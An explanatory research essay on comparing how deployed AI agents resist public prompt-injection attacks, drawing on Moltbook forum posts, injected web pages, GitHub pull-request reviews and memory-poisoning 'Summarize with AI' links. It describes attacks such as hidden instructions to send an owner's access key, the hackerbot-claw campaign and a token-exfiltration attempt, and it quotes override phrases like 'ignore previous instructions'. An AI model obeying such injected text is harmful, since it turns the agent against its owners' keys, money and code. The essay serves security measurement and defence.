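# Using Public Attacks on AI Agents to Compare How Well Deployed Agents Resist Them

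## What a public attack can reveal about the agents that read it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it do things such as browse the web, edit files, send email and run commands. Deployed agents read a lot of text written by strangers on forums, in code repositories and on web pages, and some of it contains instructions meant to take control of them. When the same attack reaches agents from several developers, researchers can treat the event as an unplanned test and compare how the agents responded. The method comes from epidemiology and the social sciences, where researchers have long studied events they could not arrange themselves.

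Suppose someone posts advice on cutting running costs to Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. The post includes a line, hidden from human readers, that instructs any agent to send its owner's access key to a certain web address. Within an hour, three agents have read the post, each running a different company's model. One sends the key. Another summarizes the advice for its owner and does nothing else. The third tries to send the key, but the software around the model blocks requests to unfamiliar addresses.

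An observer can conclude that the agent that sent the key was vulnerable to this attack, at least as its owner had set it up. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents of Chaos* that one counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, whereas robustness takes extensive evidence. The agent that only wrote a summary is therefore harder to interpret. The model may have recognised the trick, the software may have cut the post short before the hidden line, or the agent may have had no key to send. The result may also be due to chance, since a model does not always respond in the same way to the same text. Observing a thousand agents of each kind would address the problem of chance, but the observer would still not know whether the models differed or only their setups.

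### Agents, harnesses and injected instructions

A deployed agent is a model in real use, together with the software, tools, permissions and user around it. For example, OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. An accountant who connects it to Anthropic's Claude Opus and gives it access to an inbox has a different deployed agent than a student who connects it to the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and gives it access only to a calendar.

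The harness is the software that gives the model instructions and content and carries out its tool calls, such as requests to run a command or fetch a page. Some authors call it a scaffold or a framework. Shapira and colleagues describe how OpenClaw's harness inserts files with the agent's persona, operating instructions and user profile into the model's input at every turn. By default, it also prompts the model every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. A timer may therefore lead the model to read a malicious post without anyone prompting it at the time.

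Prompt injection is text written to make a model act against the instructions of the people it works for. In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the model. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot that a new session has begun and the old refund rules no longer apply. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads during its work, so that it obeys them instead of its user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an account of a large public attack competition, gives the example of a malicious log entry that leads an agent to alter file permissions across a system. The attacker needs only a place to put the text and, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, does not need access to the conversation between user and agent.

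The weakness arises because many applications join the developer's instructions and outside text into a single block of natural language, with no reliable boundary between the two (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*). In the spring 2025 competition, which tested 22 models, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

Such text is already common enough to study. Khodayari and Acharya searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two internet-scanning services, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Many come from site owners who want to confuse or detect automated visitors rather than commit a crime, and the most common wording only tells the model to return random numbers.

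### Four ways to bring an attack and an agent together

Researchers have four designs to choose from. They differ in who decides that the agent meets the attack, and in who controls the agent.

| Design | Who sets the exposure | Who controls the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Natural experiment | Attackers and events outside the researcher's control | Its own user |
| Field experiment | The researcher, who plants the text | Its own user |
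| Live test with one's own agents | The researcher, who opens the agent to live attackers or sends it to a live attack | The researcher |
| Replay | The researcher, who supplies a captured copy of the attack | The researcher |

The forum post is a natural experiment because an attacker wrote it, agents came across it during their normal routines, and the researcher collected the remaining traces afterwards. In a field experiment, the researcher would write the post, perhaps with a harmless instruction to open a link whose server log records each visit. The researcher would then know exactly what the post said and when it went up, but would also be responsible for testing agents whose owners never agreed to take part.

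In a live test in February 2026, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, four running Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them email, a chat server and command-line access. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them and found at least ten significant security breaches. Because the team owned the agents, it could read their logs and work out how each failure happened. The team did not try to estimate failure rates, and a few agents under improvised attack would be a poor basis for ranking the two models.

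Replaying attacks allows repeated trials but loses the live setting. In the last part of their study, Khodayari and Acharya replayed injections from the web to 13 models in 5,200 trials. The task was always to summarise a page, but the form in which the page reached the model varied. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when the page came as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. In a deployed agent, the harness turns the page into input, so part of what looks like the model's resistance may depend on how the harness converts pages.

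### As-if random exposure

A natural experiment is only as good as the process that determined who was exposed to what. In *Standard natural experiments* (2012), the political scientist Thad Dunning describes such studies as "not so much designed as discovered" and requires that social or political processes assign the exposure at random or as if at random. Assignment is "as if" random when nobody randomized it but it seems unrelated to anything that would affect the result.

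The classic case dates from the London cholera epidemic of 1854. Two companies had laid pipes side by side along many streets south of the Thames, so neighbouring houses could get their water from different companies. The Lambeth Company drew from the river at Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company drew from the sewage-contaminated stretch at Battersea. The physician John Snow traced the water supply of houses where people had died. Many residents could not name their company, so Snow tested samples with silver nitrate, which distinguished the two supplies because one held about forty times as much salt as the other. For the first seven weeks of the epidemic, he calculated 315 deaths per 10,000 houses among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers and 37 among Lambeth's.

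Snow's comparison is persuasive because owners or occupiers had chosen a water supplier when the companies were competing for customers, long before anyone could connect the choice with this epidemic, and he saw no difference in wealth, occupation or housing between the two groups. However, his rates don't isolate the districts where both companies had pipes, because the only count of houses covered each company's whole territory. *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow's 1854 South London 'Grand Experiment'* applies current methods to the data and still supports his conclusion. Anyone who counts agents that fell for a post will have similar trouble calculating a rate, because it is easier to find failures than to learn how many agents read the post and did nothing.

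Titiunik (2021), in *Natural Experiments*, objects that "as-if random" conflates several meanings of "random". An allocation can be haphazard and still be unfair. If a fan blows on a pile of application forms in alphabetical order, the forms that land on the floor will come mostly from one end of the alphabet, and so perhaps from some ethnic groups more than others. Under Titiunik's own definition, the researcher neither designs nor carries out the assignment, does not know its exact probabilities, and can point to an external factor that made the assignment a matter of chance.

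Titiunik also distinguishes two easily confused conditions, both of which apply to agents. Let *p* be the probability that a given agent reads the post.

- The assignment is probabilistic if *p* lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every agent in the comparison. An agent that never visits the forum has *p* = 0, and the episode holds no information about it.
- The assignment is unconfounded if *p* does not depend on how the agent would react, once the researcher has allowed for the characteristics on record. Owners who let their agents roam widely may also grant them looser permissions. In that case the agents most likely to meet the post are also the likeliest to do harm after reading it.

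An assignment can meet the first condition but fail the second. Researchers can check for imbalance only in what the records contain. For this reason, *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which updates the UK Medical Research Council's guidance, does not make as-if randomness the test of a natural experiment. It treats as-if randomness as one end of a spectrum and emphasizes understanding how the exposure came about. For a forum post, this means finding out how each agent came to read it. Agents that load the newest posts on a timer are fairly close to the random end, while agents whose owners pasted in the link and asked whether it looked suspicious are far from it.

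The comparison with Snow has a further limit. London households got their water company more or less by accident, and the company was what Snow wanted to judge. On the forum, chance determines which agents encounter the attack, but owners chose their agents' models for reasons of price, skill, employer or caution. As-if random exposure therefore makes the readers running each model a fair sample of the forum's agents running that model, but it does not make the owners of different models alike. A closer match to Snow's study would be a service that, during an outage, moved some of its users to a different model while the malicious post was still up.

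### The product question and the model question

A public attack can help researchers answer either of two questions. The product question is which deployed agent carries out injected instructions less often, as people really set it up and use it. This matters to a company choosing an assistant for its staff, which cares little whether the resistance comes from the model, a filter in the harness or cautious default permissions. The model question is which underlying model resists better when everything around it stays the same, which matters to a developer deciding what to build on. The choice of question changes how researchers score the evidence. The agent whose harness stopped it from sending the key counts as a success for the product but a failure for the model.

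Several experiments show that the same model can resist an attack in one harness and not in another. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded in a bare harness that gives the model only a command line. They repeated each with the same model, task and attack in Claude Code or Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Only 102 of the attacks (22.4%) worked again. This somewhat overstates the effect of the harness, because they repeated only successful attacks, and some of those would presumably have failed on a second try even in the same harness. Still, the drop is large enough that it is risky to assume a model's score in one harness will hold in another.

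The harness does not always matter so much. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three harnesses, and attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. Success rates varied far more across five models inside OpenClaw, from 40% to 75%. On safety tests that go beyond injection, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved the steadiest model's score by about 6 percentage points on average and the least steady model's by about 28.

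Which model resists attacks best may depend on how the attack reaches it. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave models the same hostile content in a tool's output and in a tool's description. In 44.9% of model pairs, the model that looked safer by one route looked less safe by the other. Agents normally receive forum posts as tool output, so a ranking based on forum posts may not hold for attacks in tool descriptions.

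Laboratory benchmarks suit questions about the model because the tester can keep everything around it fixed. They can also compare whole products, within limits. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents including Claude Code, OpenClaw and Google's agent toolkit in working copies of more than 50 services, such as Gmail and PayPal. Google's toolkit failed against 55.7% of indirect attacks, and Claude Code, the most robust of the group, still failed more than a quarter of the time. But Chen and colleagues chose the tasks and tools, and used an automated attacker to refine each attack against a stand-in agent until it worked well. The injections that Khodayari and Acharya collected from real pages were much less successful, with a peak success rate of 8%. The tasks also differed, so the gap does not cleanly measure attack quality, but it is a good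 reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of how often an agent will fail in use.

How an attack affects an agent in use depends on settings and habits that a tester has to guess. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that any security claim state the model and harness versions, the permissions and the exact trust boundary. A laboratory can do this for its own setup, but nobody has recorded the configurations on users' machines. A researcher has to study agents in use to learn how many owners have given an agent their passwords, how many of those owners let it browse forums overnight, and how many approve each action by hand.

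## Choosing an attack that several agents have met

The public internet contains thousands of injected instructions, but few allow a fair comparison between agents. A researcher can avoid a lot of wasted work by checking a candidate attack against four tests before gathering evidence about which agents followed it.

1. The same wording reached at least two kinds of agent. Otherwise a difference in the responses may come from a difference in the texts. Depending on the question, two kinds may mean two models or two products. Copies of one template can pass as the same wording if only a name or a number changes.
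2. The agents met it in the same period. Developers keep updating models and filters, so responses from March and October may come from what are in effect different agents under one name.
3. The response left a trace that an outsider can see, such as a reply, a vote, a label on a bug report or a visit to a web address.
4. The attacker did not tailor the text to one of the agents. An instruction to use a tool that only one agent has will fail on the others, whether or not they would have resisted it.

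The imagined Moltbook post about running costs does well on most of these. Agents running three companies' models read it within an hour, and it names no product. However, the clearest record of an agent sending its key is on the attacker's server, where nobody else can see it.

None of the tests depends on which agent failed. Attacks often become known because a particular product fell for them, so a researcher who picks attacks from the news will tend to collect the failures of whichever agent security companies watch most closely, which biases the comparison against that agent. It is safer to choose an attack before looking up how the agents responded.

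### Agent forums

A forum can quickly expose many agents to the same text. According to the security company Zenity, OpenClaw's half-hourly timer also fetches new posts for agents connected to Moltbook. To test how many agents they could reach, Zenity's researchers published posts linking to a site they controlled. The Decoder reported that more than 1,000 distinct agent endpoints from over 70 countries visited the site within a week. This was a field experiment, but an attacker's post would reach agents the same way.

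Some real posts come close to passing all four tests. *Risk Assessment Report* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) examined the forum's first 72 hours and found an account that had posted 59 duplicates of a message telling "AI agents reading this" to upvote the post and follow another account. The wording is constant, it suits any agent on the forum, and an agent that obeys does so in public, although a rising vote total does not show which accounts voted.

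*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a better candidate. An anonymous account posted a text and used hidden comments in it to ask any agent reading them to reply with the word "PINEAPPLE" and its username. An agent that complied would have left a record of its username, but not of its model.

An account is not always an independent agent. People can post through agent accounts, and Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 3,734 accounts, 13.7% of the total. The largest operation used 136 names to post the same crypto-token minting message 2,411 times. If one operator runs 136 accounts on the same setup, their responses to an attack are closer to one observation than to 136.

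### Web pages

Web pages are a larger source of injections. Khodayari and Acharya searched the two scanning services and about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They found 31,206 matches. After grouping similar cases and inspecting them by hand, they confirmed about half as injections. These are the 15,387 mentioned earlier, roughly 13 per million addresses.

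Many of the 15,387 injections are copies. Khodayari and Acharya replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders and grouped prompts that shared most of their words. This left 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the injections. For comparing agents, the number of sites that carry a template matters more than the number of copies. One template, which tells the model to return a fixed string indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 sites, so different agents had many chances to encounter it. Another had 550 copies, all on a single site.

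Google's threat intelligence team ran a similar search on several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. The team searched for phrases to find candidates, used Gemini to judge their intent, and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries and instructions meant to keep agents away, but only a small number of attempts to steal data. It published no totals but reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

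Attacks on web pages are hard to use for comparing agents because the agents may read the same page months apart. When Khodayari and Acharya looked up year-old copies of the affected pages, 65.8% already contained an injection. Many agents may read such a page over a year, but their responses usually end up in private chat windows. Some injections leave better evidence. In 2,499 cases, the text asked any AI to include something specific in its response, for example in a form or a forum sign-up. In another 598, it tried to make the agent contact an outside address or reveal itself by some other action. The site owner often holds the record of what happened, so a researcher would need the owner's help.

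Two agents that visit the same page may not receive the same text, either. Just over half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page. If a harness gives the model only the page's text, the model doesn't receive those injections.

### Pull requests with several AI reviewers

A pull request is a proposed change to a code repository, and on GitHub several companies' agents may review the same one. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests that an AI product wrote and at least one AI product reviewed, using data from January 2024 to April 2026. In 4,773 of them, the product that wrote the code and a different product both left reviews. A smaller number had reviews from two or more products other than the one that wrote the code. The number of pull requests with several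 AI reviewers must be higher, because the study excluded code written by people, as well as agents that left no recognizable signature.

This setting makes two of the tests easy to pass. When a different product reviewed the code, the median time to the first review was 1.2 minutes, so agents often read the text close together in time. They also post their reviews in public, and the main reviewers in the study (Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini Code Assist and CodeRabbit) were identifiable from their accounts or signatures.

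There are few attacks to choose from. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. They looked for text that GitHub does not display to people but that an agent receives in full, rather than for suspicious phrases. About 4.9 million items contained such text. The researchers used two language models to pick out the texts that seemed to address an AI, removed those that GitHub had copied from a project's own templates, and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

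That left 2,281 texts aimed at AI agents, about 16 per million items. Two-thirds were notes that projects had written to coordinate their own agents, and most of the rest were instructions to agents about how to write or what to leave alone. Only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, or one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 39 were in issues. The other four were in pull requests, and each addressed a particular triage or review agent that the project ran.

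The census undercounts attacks in pull requests. One of its two data sources lacks the text of pull requests after early October 2025, and the other begins in June 2026. The census also did not cover attacks written in visible text or placed in the code itself. Even so, a researcher may wait a long time for an untailored attack to reach several AI reviewers.

Two other cases on GitHub come closer. In one, an account filed a bait issue with the same wording in eleven of its own repositories. The issue told any agent that picked up the work to first star all of the account's repositories, follow the account and copy the project. These actions would be public, but the repositories had at most nine stars each, and it is unclear whether any agent followed the instructions.

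The other find is a trap set by the opency project, which hides a line in a pull request asking automated agents to add three robot emojis to the title. Contributors may use many different agents, and anyone can see whether the emojis appear. A response is harder to interpret, because an agent that follows a project's contribution rules may be doing its job properly. The trap therefore measures readiness to follow embedded text more than vulnerability to attack.

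### "Summarize with AI" links

Some companies' web pages have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already in the input box. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these prompts also contain an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, its security researchers identified 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links found in email traffic. These buttons can open Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity or Grok, and a site owner can send the same prompt to all five by changing only the address in front of it.

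The wording of the links is close to ideal, but their effects are hard to see because a successful prompt changes the assistant's stored memory, which normally only the user can inspect. Microsoft reports that the effect varied by assistant and over time, but gives no rates. It also says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot, so two assistants tested months apart could differ only because of when they were tested.

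Compliance would also be hard to interpret, because the prompt arrives in the user's own input box and the assistant has little to distinguish it from a request the user typed. This makes the attack closer to direct than to indirect prompt injection. Assistants also differ in their memory features, and one that cannot store facts between conversations will pass without resisting anything.

### Why surveys disagree about how common attacks are

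Published figures for the share of content on a single forum, Moltbook, that consists of attacks range from about 0.1% to 18%. Two of the four surveys were mentioned earlier. Of the others, *When Agents Talk*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), used a language model to sort posts, and *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) searched posts and comments for keywords. All four include material from the forum's first weeks.

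| Survey | Sample | What it counted | Number and share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | Posts with instructions meant to manipulate agents | 506 (2.6%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments | Seven kinds of attack | 15,915 (3.3%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same | Prompt injection only | About 590 (0.1%) |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 41,793 (18.3%) |
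| *When Agents Talk* | The same | Malicious posts only | 3,378 (1.5%) |
| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments | Seven kinds of injection, including marketing | 13,799 (10.1%) |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. Most of the 18.3% in *When Agents Talk* is manipulative rhetoric, such as flattery and appeals to fear, and the paper says its classifier may apply that category too widely. In Keane's first, smaller sample, about 65% of the injections tried to give the reader a new persona, with phrases like "you are now", and nearly 17% were embedded marketing. Zhang and colleagues' example of prompt injection is a post that explained a flaw in the forum's voting system and included code to exploit it, which many researchers would not call prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo use a stricter rule, under which a text is an attack only if it tries to make another party's agent act against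 that party. Without this rule, they could have counted 2,281 attacks instead of 43.

The number of attacks found also depends on the detector. Zhang and colleagues ran two detectors on the same forum data. One found about 590 prompt injections, while a separate scan for security problems found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents with phrases like "ignore previous instructions". Keyword searches also pick up people talking about attacks. When Nakibly and Babo ran one on a month of GitHub text, 116 of the 123 candidates they reviewed were false alarms, including ordinary English and security reports that quoted an attack. Language models were not reliable judges either. Nakibly and Babo's second model labelled 1,019 of the items that reached manual review as attacks, but the review confirmed only 32 of those labels. On Moltbook, 28.7% of posts touch on safety or security, so a keyword count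 there probably includes many posts that only discuss attacks.

The choice of sample can change the result too. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks reached 20% of content on the forum's second day and soon settled at about 4%, so a survey of launch week will show a higher attack rate than one of the following month. A few busy accounts can also write a large share of the attacks. In Keane's first sample of 47,735 items, one account wrote 27% of the 4,209 injections. Keane gives the injection rate in that sample as 18.85% and says this account explains why it was higher than the 10.07% in a later, larger sample. But 4,209 out of 47,735 is 8.8%, so by the published counts the rate rose slightly in the later sample.

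These shares are of limited use for choosing an attack. A forum where 10% of posts are injections may offer nothing to compare if each injection is tailored to one agent or if the agents' responses aren't visible. A single text that hundreds of agents read would be more useful.

### Crude attacks and skilled attackers

Most of the attacks in these surveys are crude. Khodayari and Acharya found that 99% of web injections simply tell the model to drop its task and do something else. More than half try to make it produce garbage, and only 13 of the 15,387 try to extract secrets or hidden instructions. Google mostly saw experiments and pranks by individual site owners, and few signs of the more advanced methods that security researchers had already published. In replays, compliance with the web injections was low, and four of the five models that Nakibly and Babo tested carried out none of the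 43 GitHub attacks.

An agent that survives such an attack has therefore shown very little about how it would fare against a skilled attacker. If every agent in a comparison ignores an instruction to return random numbers, they have all passed an easy test and may still differ greatly. Even a clear difference in results could be misleading, because a product with a filter for "ignore previous instructions" would do very well against the common templates, but an attacker who knew about the filter would use other words.

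The search methods make this worse. Google began by searching for stock phrases, as did Khodayari and Acharya. The security company Forcepoint did the same, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. All three collections would miss a carefully written injection that avoids those phrases.

Skilled attacks exist, but they tend to be tailored to a particular agent. In July 2026, somebody filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. A hidden comment addressed the agent that checks the project for duplicate reports and told it to use its real command-line tool to copy an access token, encoded so that GitHub would not mask it in the logs. Nakibly and Babo found that nine of the 43 attackers' texts named the target's own tools or output fields in this way, and 24 addressed a specific agent. Such a text is a serious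 test for its target but provides little evidence about any other agent.

Persuasive writing may be the best source of harder attacks that suit any agent that reads them. The Decoder reports that in Zenity's experiments, posts with a narrative worked where crude injections did not. An attacker could write a good story without knowing the agent's tools or tailoring the story to them. Such a story would also be harder to find by searching for phrases, so a researcher would probably have to discover it through its effects.

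### A campaign that fails the tests: hackerbot-claw

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking well-known code repositories. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent powered by Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, lists seven targets, including projects of Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog, and concludes that the only defence that held was Claude's detection of prompt injection. The campaign does not show that Claude resists attacks better than its competitors.

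In six of the seven repositories, the attacker did not try to persuade a language model of anything. It tried to make an automated workflow run a shell command, which it planted in a script, a branch name or a file name. These are ordinary software flaws, and no model had a chance to refuse. (Sharma's totals for the targets where the attacker managed to run code or otherwise broke in vary between four and six.)

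The seventh repository, ambient-code/platform, used Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review pull requests. The attacker replaced CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads as trusted instructions, with instructions to edit a page, commit the change and post a fake approval. The model refused and warned the maintainers. In a second pull request, the attacker disguised the instructions as review guidelines, and the model refused again.

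Datadog's own account, *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper), adds two more refusals. The same attacker filed two issues in the company's main repository, where a workflow based on Claude sorts incoming reports. In one, the attacker told the model to label every open issue, and in the other, to change the file that records who is responsible for which code. The model followed neither instruction. Less than two hours earlier that morning, the attacker had run a command in another Datadog repository through a malicious file name, but that attack was against a script rather than a model.

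The campaign passes the tests for period and visible outcome, because it lasted only days and there are published records of what the model wrote in all four cases. It fails on wording and tailoring, because the four injections all differed and the attacker wrote them for the workflows they targeted. CLAUDE.md is Claude Code's own instruction file, and the Datadog texts mentioned both a warning in that workflow's system prompt and the workflow's output file, claude.txt. No other company's model received the same text in any of the four cases, so Claude can't be ranked against another agent.

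The refusals are also only modest evidence of Claude's own resistance. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6 and 40.7% against Sonnet 4.5. A model with odds like these would usually refuse four times in a row. At ambient-code, the harness also limited the model to a few commands for reading and commenting, so it could not have committed the change even if it had tried. A better attack for comparing agents is the malicious release of the software package Nx in August 2025, which tried to use three companies' coding agents on the machines it infected.

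## Establishing which agents saw the attack and what they did

Once researchers have chosen an attack, they need to know three things about each agent in the comparison: whether the attack text entered its input (exposure), which model and harness it was running (identity), and what it did next (outcome). The agent's owner could probably find all three in its logs, but an outsider has to piece them together from traces on other people's systems. Few sources supply more than one or two.

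| Source | Exposure | Identity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's feed log | Accounts that fetched the post | Account name | None |
| Log of a linked web server | Only visitors that followed the link | Network address and browser details | The visit |
| Public reply | Only accounts that replied | Account name | What the agent wrote |
| Repository event | Agents that reviewed, commented or edited | Often the product, from its account | The public action |
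| Payment on a public blockchain | Only agents that paid | Wallet address | Amount and time |

Only the forum's operator has the feed log. An outsider can fetch the same feed every few seconds and record which posts it contains, but this shows only when a post was available, not which agents read it.

Replies sometimes show a refusal directly. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes Moltbook posts that tried to make agents build a tool for transferring cryptocurrency without asking their owners. Some agents replied with warnings to other agents. These agents had evidently read the attack and recognised it, but Zenity Labs did not establish whether any other agent had sent money.

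A payment record could help with that kind of attack. If the attacker names a wallet on a public blockchain, anyone can look up what it received. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found 12,470 Ethereum addresses in Moltbook content and confirmed a transaction history for 3,529 of them. But a payment doesn't show which model the payer used, and it may have come from a person or from another of the attacker's wallets.

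GitHub has the most complete public record. An AI reviewer normally comments on a pull request whether or not it obeys an instruction hidden there, so even a review that doesn't follow the instruction shows that the agent processed the pull request. However, the harness may have removed the instruction before the model received the text.

### The missing denominator

A compliance rate is the number of agents that obeyed an attack divided by the number exposed to it. Suppose 1,000 agents running model A read a malicious post and 50 obey it, while 100 agents running model B read it and 10 obey. The rates are 5% and 10%, so B is less resistant even though fewer of its agents obeyed. An outsider can often count only the agents that obeyed, because agents that read an attack and ignore it usually leave no trace.

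Moltbook's public data doesn't show every agent that read a post. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts from the forum's first 40 days and found that 45.8% received neither a comment nor an upvote. Any one of those posts may have had no readers or hundreds.

Using only the accounts that replied as the denominator would bias the comparison, because a model that comments more freely will have more visible refusals and so a lower apparent compliance rate. A comment is also poor evidence that the agent took in the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a language model trained to detect whether one message supports, disputes or rephrases another, and it found none of these relations for 64.6% of comments. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, and some of these accounts may be scripts that reply to everything.

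Researchers can avoid the problem by running the forum themselves. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes MissClaw, a private copy of Moltbook in which the experimenters control what five OpenClaw agents read. They know exactly how many agents saw the attack, but all five run Claude Haiku 4.5 and none has a real user. On the live forum, researchers first have to establish how posts reach agents.

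### How Moltbook delivers a post

An owner connects an OpenClaw agent to Moltbook by installing a file of instructions called a skill. The skill includes an instruction to add a Moltbook check to the agent's recurring checklist. At each check, the agent downloads another file from the forum, heartbeat.md, and follows the steps in it.

The interval between checks has changed. Goldberg's *The Mechanics Behind MoltBook* quotes an instruction to check in after "4+ hours". Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the files and found that the interval changed to 30 minutes on February 5, 2026. A study that covers both periods therefore mixes agents with very different chances of reading any one post.

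Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* lists the three main requests for posts in heartbeat.md:

- the 15 newest posts from the communities and accounts the agent follows
- the 15 newest posts on the whole forum
- the top 10 posts in the "hot" ranking

New agents follow the largest communities by default, including one called general, which produced most of the traffic. So the first two lists were nearly identical.

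An ordinary post did not stay on them for long. Zenity Labs reports that automated cryptocurrency posts arrived in general every few seconds and pushed a new post out of the top 15 in less than a minute, but elsewhere in the same account gives the visible period as five to ten minutes. The true period depends on the day. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a peak of 148,897 posts in a day in mid-February, enough to replace all 15 posts every nine seconds on average. In the week before February 25, the average was 12,176 posts a day, which would keep a post visible for just under two minutes. A researcher should calculate the period from the timestamps of the posts that followed the attack.

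If a post stays on the list for *w* minutes and an agent checks every *T* minutes, at times unrelated to the post, the agent will fetch it with probability *w*/*T* (as long as *w* is smaller than *T*). An agent that checks every half hour has a 1 in 6 chance of fetching a post that stays listed for five minutes, and a 1 in 30 chance if the post stays listed for one minute. For an agent that checks every four hours, the chances fall to 1 in 48 and 1 in 240.

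Exposure through a timer is close to random, but only among agents that check equally often. Owners can change the interval, and those running expensive models have a reason to lengthen it. The schedule in the heartbeat file is also only a suggestion, so agents may skip checks, and some models may skip more than others. Multiplying the number of active agents by *w*/*T* therefore gives only a rough estimate of how many fetched the post.

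Attacks in the hot ranking would be much easier to study. Zenity Labs found posts that had stayed near the top for more than 17 days. An agent that followed the checklist would have fetched such a post hundreds of times. Nearly every active agent would therefore have been exposed, and the number of active agents would be a reasonable denominator. However, it would be difficult to get an attack there, because Zenity Labs estimated that a new post needed about 1,100 upvotes to enter the top 10.

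### Zenity's tracked links

In the campaign mentioned earlier, Zenity Labs also tested whether posts could make agents act. The tracked links in its posts led to a server that recorded each visitor's connection details.

The first post, written by hand, received five upvotes and several comments and brought the first visits. When the researchers posted it again, the forum, which bans duplicates, suspended their account for 24 hours. A reworded version received no upvotes or comments. The researchers could not tell whether the wording explained the difference or whether a few active agents had happened to check in while the first post was visible.

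After testing different styles in the laboratory, the researchers settled on posts about an "agent mesh", a supposed project to help agents coordinate. They created several accounts because new accounts could post only once every two hours on their first day and once every 30 minutes after that. Automated jobs wrote a different post each time, added the link and published it, mostly in "general". The researchers' accounts also upvoted the posts to make them look credible. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from Zenity's own accounts, and 19 comments from others.

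The server recorded more than 1,600 visits in less than a week. They came from more than 1,000 unique IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. These addresses are the "agent endpoints" mentioned earlier. They were spread across more than 70 countries, with 468 in the United States, 72 in Germany and 33 in the United Kingdom. Zenity Labs describes each visit as an agent that fetched a post, read it and decided to follow the link.

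The log doesn't fully support that inference, because the number of addresses can differ from the number of agents. Several agents in one office or behind one private network service can share an address, which makes the count too low. The count can also be too high, because a home connection can change its address and a hosting service can send one agent's requests through several. Zenity Labs also reports the total inconsistently, giving more than 1,000 unique agents in its results but "hundreds" in its conclusion.

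Some visitors may not have been agents. People also read Moltbook and can click on links, and search engines and security scanners follow links automatically. Messaging apps often fetch a page to show a preview, so an agent that sent the post to its owner could have caused a visit without opening the link. Zenity Labs states that its map includes only requests from agents, but it doesn't explain how it excluded other requests.

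Zenity's researchers also found that other accounts had republished variations of their posts. If these copies kept the link, some visitors had read a version Zenity did not write. Giving each original post its own link would show which original a visit traced back to, but not whether the visitor had read that post or a copy of it.

Even a visit that certainly came from an agent is weak evidence of a successful attack. Agents often open links to learn more about what they are reading, and a cautious agent might open this one and then refuse to do anything harmful. Some harnesses may also fetch links automatically. The campaign measured how far a post could reach and how many visitors it could attract, not how many agents would have given up a password.

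Despite all this, hundreds of agents probably followed the links. Crawlers and preview services tend to work from a limited number of data centres, which would not easily account for visits from 70 countries, and the comments show that some accounts responded to the posts. The exact number is much less certain. The researchers could have measured background traffic by putting a second link in an ordinary post, with no encouragement to open it. They could also have asked agents to add their usernames to the address, which would have tied visits to accounts. Both changes would mean further tests on agents whose owners had not agreed to take part.

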